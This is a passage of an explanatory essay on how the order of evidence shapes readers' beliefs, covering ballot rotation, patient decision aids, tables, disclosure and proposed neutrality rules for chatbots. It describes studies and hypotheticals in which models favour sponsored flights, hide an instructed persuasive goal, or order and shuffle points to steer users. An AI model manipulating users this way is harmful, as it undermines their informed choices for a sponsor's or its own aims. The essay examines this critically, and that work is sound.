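A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that order has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Researchers should decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. *Sample Size Justification*, a guide to planning studies, lists rejecting particular effect sizes as one reason for choosing a sample size.

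In stage 2, the threshold might be a difference of 0.1 between the early-placement scores under opposite goals. If a model clearly pursued both goals, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.05, that would be good evidence that its order didn't depend on the goal in those tasks. In stage 3, ruling out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction would take about 1,700 people per group, assuming the true effect is zero. Even then, the average could combine primacy in some readers with recency in others, so researchers should also check whether the same people respond to order consistently across topics.

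A model might adapt the order of its evidence to its goal and its readers without changing anyone's mind. That would count against the claim that it shifts beliefs, but it would also suggest that the ordering was aimed at shifting them, and a later version might succeed.

Reversing a model's goal can't show whether training rewarded the order of its evidence. Suppose training made a model put benefits first in every answer because raters found those answers more convincing. The model would keep the same order under both goals, as would one that had copied the layout of drug leaflets. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare early-placement scores before and after the model's training on human ratings. They could also have the reward model score the same answer with benefits first and with benefits last. If the benefits-first version scored higher, they would have to ask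 raters whether it was more convincing or merely easier to follow. Outsiders can do much of this with open models whose developers publish the earlier versions and the reward model, but for most commercial chatbots they would need the developer's help.

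## Which ways of presenting evidence weaken order effects?

Some remedies for order effects keep a reader's conclusion the same whichever order they see. Others vary the order from reader to reader, so that the errors cancel across a population even though each reader is as susceptible as before. Election officials do this when they change the order of names from one ballot to another.

### Rotating names on a ballot

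Ballots have a similar problem, though they present options rather than evidence. Voters who stop at the first acceptable name give the top candidate an advantage. In 1975 the California Supreme Court struck down ballots that listed incumbents first or names alphabetically, and the legislature introduced a lottery. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random and use that order to alphabetize the candidates. For statewide offices, they also rotate the names through the state's 80 assembly districts, moving the first name in one district to the bottom in the next.

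Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the lottery to measure how much candidates gained from coming first in statewide elections between 1978 and 2002. The average gains, in percentage points of the vote, were:

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
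| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The two figures near zero have standard errors of about 0.5, so they rule out an average gain of much more than a point for the major parties in general elections. An earlier study reported that George W. Bush did 9.5 points better in California in 2000 where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. When Ho and Imai reanalysed the data, allowing for the way names rotate, this difference was no longer statistically significant. Being listed first gained him about 1 point compared with all his other positions.

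Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, also found little sign that candidates gained from being listed first in eight statewide races in California's 1998 general election. Being first often made no difference. Where position did matter, the effect was usually very small and favoured the last name about as often as the first. Two of the three researchers had worked for the city of Compton in a lawsuit about ballot order, but Ho and Imai's larger analysis supports their finding for major-party candidates.

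Party labels probably explain why order matters so little in these races. A voter who knows which party they support doesn't need to read down the list. In a primary, all the candidates for a nomination belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help. Ho and Imai estimate that order could have changed the winner in up to 12% of the primaries they studied.

Rotating candidates' names across ballots weakens order effects more than drawing a single random order. California randomises the order in most local races but doesn't rotate it, so whoever wins the draw comes first on every ballot. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 local elections and found that coming first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to their chance of winning. Every candidate has the same chance of coming first,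 but the draw still decides some elections. Democratic Audit's *There are costs and benefits to rotating the names of candidates* reports that random placement replaced alphabetical order in Australia after 1984 but did not fully remove the effect of position.

Rotation balances only some order effects. Suppose officials rotate three names through the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each candidate comes first once, but B comes directly after A twice and never directly after C. This matters because *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects* found that candidates do worse when they come directly after a stronger one. Using all six orders would fix the imbalance, though Alvarez and colleagues warn that more rotation adds cost and may cause confusion.

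Candidates can also benefit unequally from rotation, which equalises only how often each one comes first. Freeder and colleagues found that, among candidates who weren't incumbents, coming first added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. In a two-candidate race the gains must be equal, because one candidate's gain is the other's loss, but with three or more candidates they can differ.

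A chatbot could do something similar by shuffling its points for each user. In section 4, the belief-adjustment model predicted that someone who read the six sentences about the migraine tablet as a single answer would end with a belief of 0.61 if the benefits came first and 0.39 if the risks did. If half of users saw each order, the average would be 0.50, and the manufacturer would gain nothing overall. But if people take the tablet when they think it more likely than not to suit them, everyone who saw the benefits first would take it and everyone who saw the risks first would refuse.

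In an election, these errors can offset each other because officials add up the votes. Patients decide separately, so a patient who wrongly refuses the tablet isn't helped by another who wrongly takes it. Shuffling would still prevent the model, or a sponsor, from choosing the order that suits its conclusion, so it works better against the exploitation of order effects than against the effects themselves.

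### Alternating the two sides

Another option is to mix the benefits and risks within one answer. A search engine could likewise alternate pages that support a claim with pages that oppose it. Whether this should help depends on how the reader updates, as the models from sections 2 to 4 show when applied to the six sentences. All the orders below start with a benefit, and a Bayesian reader would finish at 0.50 in every case:

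| Order of benefits (B) and risks (R) | Judges after each sentence | Judges once at the end | Distorts towards the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBRRR | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| BRBRBR | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| BRRBBR | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Alternating supporting evidence with risks weakens order effects for readers who update their belief after every sentence. Each risk lowers their belief before it has risen far, so every item can change it by a similar amount. Alternating doesn't help readers who judge only once, at the end, because they still anchor on the first sentence.

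The last column uses section 3's example of a reader who treats every item as 1.5 times as favourable to the leading side as it is. The three benefits and three risks cancel, but the reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of the tablet at each of the five sentences after the first. That leaves odds of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1. Simple alternation doesn't change this, because there are never two risks in a row to overturn the tablet's lead. The third order briefly puts the risks ahead, which cancels part of the distortion.

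These are predictions about human readers, not results. They suggest that an answer can look even-handed and still favour whichever side it presents first.

### Trials with patients

Designers of patient decision aids (leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments) have a practical reason to care about the order of risks and benefits. Bergus, Levin and Elstein, in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, found a recency effect for low-risk treatments. People who learned about the risks after the benefits tended to view these treatments less favourably and were less likely to consent to them. For high-risk treatments, order had no detectable effect, however large the benefits were.

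Perhaps patients give a serious risk a lot of weight wherever it appears. If so, order matters least for the most dangerous treatments, and leaflet designers could concentrate on the milder ones. But the study may have missed a small effect, so it would be risky to assume that order is harmless in a leaflet about major surgery.

*Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (2010) reports a randomised trial that varied the order in which women read about the risks and benefits of tamoxifen, a drug that can reduce the risk of breast cancer. Order influenced how they perceived the drug, except among those who also received information about competing health risks. The extra information may have given them a standard for judging the figures, so that they relied less on whichever stood out. Party labels may help voters in a similar way.

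This is one of the most useful results for chatbots, because the remedy works on the individual reader and doesn't require anyone to find a neutral order. For the migraine tablet, a chatbot could say how many people become drowsy on other migraine medicines. However, a model could exploit this remedy too, by choosing a comparison that makes the tablet look better.

### Settling preferences before comparing

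Carlson and colleagues reduced primacy by encouraging people to consider one brand at a time (section 3). This may have worked because leader-supporting distortion requires one option to be ahead. Someone who reads everything about one brand before turning to the other isn't comparing the two when they read the early features, so a comparison can't bias how they interpret those features. The brands still have to come in some order, though, and the method is less useful to someone deciding about a single tablet.

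People can also decide what they think of a feature before they know which option has it. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, asked students to choose between products such as backpacks and hotels. Some first read a list of possible features, such as canvas, nylon or rubber for a backpack, without learning which product had which. Carlson and Bond expected these students to form opinions, such as "I like nylon", that would be hard to shift later.

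They tested this on three influences that shouldn't change a choice, none of which was the order of evidence. One was a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of its rivals, which usually makes that rival more popular. In the last of the four studies, some students made their own lists of the features that might matter to them in a hotel. Adding a decoy raised the share choosing the hotel it was meant to favour from 56% to 76% among students who made no list, but only from 58% to 61% among those who did.

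The four studies were small, and a rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that in three of them the difference between the groups with and without a list could be due to chance. But the difference was in the same direction in all four, which makes the general conclusion fairly convincing.

There is indirect but promising evidence that showing people the possible features in advance would also weaken order effects. Carlson and Bond describe an experiment by Carlson and Pearo (2004) in which people who had seen the possible features beforehand did not distort new information towards the leading option, while people who hadn't seen them did. If this distortion causes much of the primacy effect in consumer choices, removing it should make the order of the features matter less. Seeing the features in advance might do little for a reader who gives too much weight to the most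 recent evidence.

A chatbot could try this by asking users how they feel about drowsiness, blood tests and cost before it describes any migraine treatment. But the replies would also help a model with a persuasive goal choose an effective order for each user (section 3).

### Asking for a table

A table shows all the evidence at once and makes it easy to compare options on the same feature. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten studies that asked patients or other users whether a decision aid was balanced. When the aid had a side-by-side display, between 70% and 96% said it was balanced. For the other four aids, two of which may have had such a display, between 16% and 57% did.

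The studies covered different aids, so something other than the display could explain the gap. More importantly, they measured whether people thought the aid was balanced, not whether reordering its information would have changed their decisions. People can easily miss a slant, as most of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers did when a chatbot promoted certain books. Abhyankar and colleagues call for studies that compare different ways of improving balance.

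Keeping the evidence visible may not be enough to weaken order effects. In Miller and colleagues' study (section 3), being able to look back at earlier facts didn't weaken the first fact's influence on students' choices. Those students saw the facts one at a time. A table shows them together, but readers still have to start with one row or column.

A study from May 2026 shows a striking effect of tables, but on models as writers, not on human readers. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated Wu and colleagues' test of sponsored flights (section 7) with twelve models, which again chose between an expensive sponsored flight and a cheaper one. The researchers then added a sentence of up to thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message. The models recommended the sponsored flight at these rates:

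| Request added to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, although one small IBM model still made them 8% of the time. But the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked almost as well by itself in the open models. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without that instruction. The table may have helped the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but both are old.

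The study doesn't show that tables weaken order effects, because the researchers didn't vary the order of the evidence and nobody made a decision after reading the answers. The result is still useful to someone buying a flight, because a clear rule such as "pick the cheapest" leaves the model little freedom to favour a sponsor. Someone choosing a migraine treatment has no rule that simple, so asking for a table might protect them less.

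### Disclosing that a chatbot wants to persuade

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using facts and evidence and following an instruction to hide its goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants received different disclosures:

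| What participants were told | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. People probably learned nothing new from it, since almost everyone in the unlabelled group also realised they were talking to an AI.

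Disclosing the goal and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who received this disclosure argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who received no disclosure. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because the same card revealed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal.

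Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured overall persuasion and did not vary the order of the chatbot's arguments. A reader who becomes more sceptical of every argument might be less affected by their order, but they might also discount earlier and later arguments by different amounts. To find out, researchers would have to test both orders with and without the disclosure. Disclosure also doesn't always work so well. In Salvi and colleagues' study, a warning and labels made no significant difference to how many shoppers chose a sponsored book (section 6).

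This kind of disclosure also depends on someone having instructed the model to persuade users. If training rewarded a particular order of evidence because it convinced raters, there might be no instruction to disclose, and the developer might not know that the order was persuasive.

A chatbot that shuffled its points could tell users that the order was random. A similar statement largely removed the effect of order in one of the studies Schwarz describes (section 1). The notice would give individual readers some protection, in addition to what shuffling does for the population. But it would only correct what readers infer from position. One line of text is unlikely to remove the rest of the order effect, since recency effects persisted even after training on the task (section 2).

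## Should models be required to present evidence in a neutral order?

A developer or regulator who wanted neutral order would first have to define it, and the possible definitions lead to quite different answers. There are at least six candidate rules:

- Random order: the model shuffles its points afresh for every answer.
- Rotation across users: the developer fixes a set of orders and gives each one to an equal share of users.
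- Alternation: the model switches back and forth between points for and points against.
- Order by relevance or strength: the points that matter most to the user, or that have the best evidence behind them, come first.
- Order chosen by the user: the model asks for a preference or follows one the user has stated.
- Order independent of the conclusion: any order is acceptable if the model would have used the same one while favouring the opposite conclusion.

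Suppose a user asks whether the migraine tablet works at all, and the evidence (again invented) is lopsided. Three large trials found that the tablet prevents migraines, but a trial of 30 patients found no benefit and one doctor reported that few patients improved. The table shows the belief-adjustment model's prediction of the reader's final belief that the tablet works when each rule is applied to these five items. The starting belief and sensitivities are the same as in section 2. Each large trial (T) has a strength of +0.6, and the two objections (O), the small trial and the doctor's report, have a strength of −0.1 each.

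| Rule | Order | Judges once at the end | Judges after each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any of ten | 0.65 on average | 0.78 on average |
| Rotation | TTTOO or OOTTT | 0.69 or 0.59 | 0.75 or 0.81 |
| Alternation | TOTOT | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Strength | TTTOO | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| User asks for objections first | OOTTT | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Independent of conclusion (here, oldest first) | OTTOT | 0.59 | 0.79 |

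Every reader ends up thinking the tablet probably works, so order matters less here than it did when the benefits and risks were equally strong (section 2). Order could still change some decisions. A patient who judges once at the end and wants to be at least 60% sure the tablet works would take it under the strength rule and refuse it under the oldest-first rule.

The last rule in the list overlaps with the others. Random order always satisfies it, but alternation does so only if the model's conclusion doesn't determine which side goes first. Ordering by strength needs more care, because a model that favours the tablet on account of the three trials will also put those trials first. That is fine as long as it would still put them first when told to argue against the tablet. If it then ranked the doctor's report first, its order would depend on its conclusion. Tying strength to something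 outsiders can check, such as the number of patients, would make it harder for the model to change its ranking to suit its conclusion.

### The case for a rule

Readers can't easily protect themselves from an influence they don't notice, such as the distortion in section 3's restaurant experiment, and chatbot users have no second version of the answer to compare with the first.

A habit of presenting evidence in a particular order also matters more when one system advises many people. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a fixed habit, which is equally likely to be starting with a treatment's benefits or starting with its risks. About 95% of the time, between 47% and 53% of them will start with the benefits, so the effects of their habits roughly cancel across patients. If all those patients instead ask the same chatbot and it always starts with the benefits, the effects don't cancel.

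Small shifts in the same direction can have large consequences. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and co-authors. Conversations with several language models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts", but not to persuade anyone. Stray points out that two points was more than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote that year. The experiment measured the effect of whole conversations, so it can't show how much the order of the arguments contributed.

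Developers already make choices about order. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a February 2026 update that made GPT-5.2 Instant more reliable at putting the most important information first in advice and how-to answers. An entry from March describes reducing "teaser-style phrasing", such as an offer to tell the user three more things, which affects order by holding a point back until the next turn. Both changes probably help users, but somebody has to decide what is most important, and a published rule would let outsiders check how the model does so.

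### Objections and replies

No single answer can present evidence in a neutral order, because some item has to come first. But a rule could still require a model to pick the order in a neutral way, as California's ballot lottery does for candidates. The lottery stops officials from giving the first position to a candidate they like, though it doesn't remove any advantage of being listed first.

Another objection is that readers can use position to judge importance (section 1), and shuffling the evidence removes that information, which could be dangerous. If a user mentions that she is pregnant, the answer should open with the warning that the tablet is unsafe in pregnancy, but a random order could put it last. This is a good reason to reject random order as a general rule and to prefer ordering by relevance. Models could still be required to choose an order that doesn't depend on their conclusion,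 because the warning would come first whether the model was recommending the tablet or advising against it.

Alternation can create false balance. In the example, it pairs two of the three large trials with a tiny trial and an anecdote, and a reader who skims might conclude that the experts are divided. To keep alternating, a model might even look for a third objection or drop the third trial. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that presenting opposing views equally can mislead people about how credible each one is. The model could state the weight of each item, for example "one trial, with only 30 patients", but that relies on readers taking the statement seriously. Alternation is also least useful when the evidence is lopsided, because order then has less effect on readers. It makes more sense when the two sides are about equally strong.

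The strongest practical objection to requiring a neutral order is that people want the answer first. Someone who asks whether a drug works would rather read "yes, according to three large trials" than work through five items to find out. Opening with a fair conclusion also protects readers who stop early, because it takes into account all the evidence rather than just the first item on a list.

However, a conclusion at the top can make the reader favour it early and read everything after it as support, much as the commercials did in section 3. This does limited harm if the conclusion is right, but the danger is greater when the decision depends on the reader's own priorities, as it does when the tablet works but makes some people drowsy. A reasonable compromise would be to put the answer first for factual questions, and for personal decisions to give the considerations before any recommendation.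 Users could ask for the opposite order in either case.

A more general objection comes from *Claude’s new constitution*, in which Anthropic says it prefers broad principles to specific rules because models can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic also grants that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable. A rule that fixed the order of every answer would fail in this way, as the pregnancy example shows. Requiring instead that the order not depend on the conclusion would let the model choose any order for a good reason, and researchers could still test whether it complies by reversing its goal (section 7).

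### Why a steering assistant might shuffle

Presenting evidence in random order may serve the purposes of an assistant designed to steer its users, even though it looks like the fairest rule because nobody chooses the result. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, makes this argument in a column about research with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit.

Banchio notes that an assistant controls which options users see and in what order, but the users make the choice. The assistant must decide how to steer them without fully knowing their preferences, so one that always follows the same logic is fragile. Banchio compares it to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers accept, and others ignore the waiter and choose for themselves. An assistant that varies the order of its questions and recommendations can be at least somewhat effective with every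 kind of user.

Suppose the assistant wants all its readers to take the tablet, but some side with whichever point comes first and others with whichever comes last. If it always puts the benefits first and the risks last, it persuades only the first group. If it tosses a coin to choose the order for each reader, it persuades about half of them, whatever the mix. If it knew that 70% were in the first group, it would do better to put the benefits first every time. Randomising helps the assistant in this example because it doesn't know the mix, so it would have less need to randomise if it learned more about its users.

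A random order doesn't prove that a model is neutral. A model trying to steer users could randomize the order and still choose which points to include. It could also randomize among only some of the possible orders. For example, three benefits and three risks can form 20 patterns of benefit and risk, and four of them both open and close with a benefit. A model that picked among those four at random would give varied answers, but users would never see a risk first or last.

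Section 7's early-placement score averages exactly zero across the four patterns, but recording the first and last items of each answer would quickly show that the model keeps putting benefits in both positions. Under a fair shuffle, an answer has a one in five chance of starting and ending with a benefit, so ten such answers in a row would happen about once in ten million attempts.

On transparency, Banchio also concludes that a fully predictable algorithm is systematically fragile, and that regulators should accept some unpredictability for these systems to work properly. That is a fair point about an assistant that shares its user's aims, which still has to cope with not knowing the user's tastes. When the aims diverge, the fragility helps the user. Diners who know that the waiter always starts with the most expensive dish can discount the recommendation, and a published, predictable order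 would let chatbot users do the same.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible for both AI systems and people. Moderate views are a political position too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intent behind it is hidden. Language models' outputs also vary, so even a model that was neutral on average could give a biased answer.

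The last point applies directly to shuffling, which balances errors only across patients (section 8). The point about verification applies less well, because neutrality of order is a narrower aim than political neutrality and much easier to test. It is hard to say what a politically neutral answer about abortion would contain, but researchers can use the methods in section 7 to test the order of an answer without settling that.

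Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Several of these have counterparts for order:

- Reasonable pluralism means presenting all reasonable views. This makes order more important, because the views need a sequence, and long answers can overload readers.
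- Output transparency means labelling a biased answer as biased. For order, a model could add "largest studies first" or "in random order".
- Uniform neutrality means giving similar answers whoever is asking. In symbols, $M(x|K) \approx M(x|L)$, where $M$ is the model, $x$ is the question, and $K$ and $L$ are two sets of background data. It would prevent a model from tailoring its order to a user's weaknesses, but also from telling a lorry driver about drowsiness first.
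- Neutrality through diversity means having many models with different leanings. If some put benefits first and others put risks first, their habits would partly cancel, as the doctors' did. Someone who uses only one chatbot would gain nothing.

The paper rates each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. Uniform neutrality does well on everything except user agency, and reasonable pluralism fails on safety and clarity. No technique meets all five criteria, so a developer has to choose one to suit the situation.

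Stray's proposal, maximum equal approval, is more specific. Researchers would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides reach equally. Suppose a model writes three versions of an answer on whether to abolish the Electoral College, with the same arguments in different orders, and a survey finds these (invented) approval rates:

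| Order | Supporters of abolition | Opponents of abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Case for abolition first | 74% | 58% |
| Case against abolition first | 60% | 72% |
| Alternating | 66% | 66% |

Stray's rule would select the alternating version. The rule is more practical than abstract definitions because developers could train a model to predict these ratings. But it might not work well for order, because it relies on people to judge whether an answer is fair, and people often don't notice when order influences them. Committed supporters and opponents might both approve of an answer that moves undecided readers several points in one direction. A developer who used the survey would also need to measure what undecided readers believe after reading each version.

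Stray also explains why a model shouldn't aim to leave beliefs unchanged. A model trained to do so would resist any change of mind, including one that the evidence justifies, and might hide important facts or even lie. A user who doubts that the tablet works should become more confident after reading about three large trials, but if such a model chose the order, it would put the trials wherever the user was least likely to give them weight. A sensible rule would aim to make readers' conclusions depend less on the order of the evidence while still letting the evidence change their minds.

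### What developers' own rules imply

OpenAI once had a default close to the one Stray criticises. The first version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It also included "Assume an objective point of view". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists only the second of these among the defaults for the February 2025 version.

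The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document is now organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Two of the others are relevant to the order in which a model presents evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

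Deliberately exploiting order would be hard to reconcile with these principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Under the quoted passage, the model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. By that standard, a model could move the blood tests to the top of its answer because the user seemed to have forgotten them, but it couldn't put them where they were least noticeable just because it had concluded that the user ought to take the tablet.

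The principles are much less clear about unintended habits. A model that always lists benefits first could still be truthful and objective in tone, and these accounts describe no principle that specifies where evidence should go. OpenAI has removed most of its detailed style guidance, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. That fits the rule that users choose the order, but most users will never state a preference, so the model still needs a default.

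KIberblick also describes new guidance on memory that could limit personalised ordering. Under this guidance, users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately. If a chatbot put the tablet's low price first because it remembered the user was short of money, it should be able to explain this when asked.

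OpenAI has also committed, in its *Model Spec* (2025), not to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version left these "red line" principles unchanged. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Putting sponsored evidence first to make money for OpenAI would conflict with these commitments. But most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can change, so a bookshop could probably still tell a model to show certain books first. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

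Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its mainline Claude models to behave. According to Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, its honesty standards include being non-deceptive and non-manipulative. Exploiting order involves only true statements, so the ban on manipulation seems more relevant than the ban on deception. A model would be manipulating the user, in any ordinary sense of the word, if it put a risk in the middle of its answer so that the user would overlook it, but not if it had merely picked up the order used in drug leaflets. Rewarded ordering (section 1) falls between these cases, and the word "non-manipulative" alone doesn't settle whether it is allowed.

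### Manipulation under EU law

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention the order of evidence, but since February 2025 Article 5 has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

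Exploiting order would rarely meet all these conditions. A chatbot that used order to steer someone towards a sponsored novel wouldn't cause significant harm, but one that used it to play down the tablet's danger in pregnancy might, if the patient took the tablet as a result. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the order appreciably impaired the patient's ability to decide, even though the chatbot had included the warning. An average shift of a few points across thousands of readers would be weak evidence about any one of them.

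The ban applies whether the distortion is an aim or only an effect, so it could cover an order that training rewarded. But unless the technique is subliminal, it must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear whether an order that emerged from training would qualify. The Act's recitals add that ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with the law, and the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A company that told its chatbot to open with a product's advantages would probably argue that advertisements have always done this.
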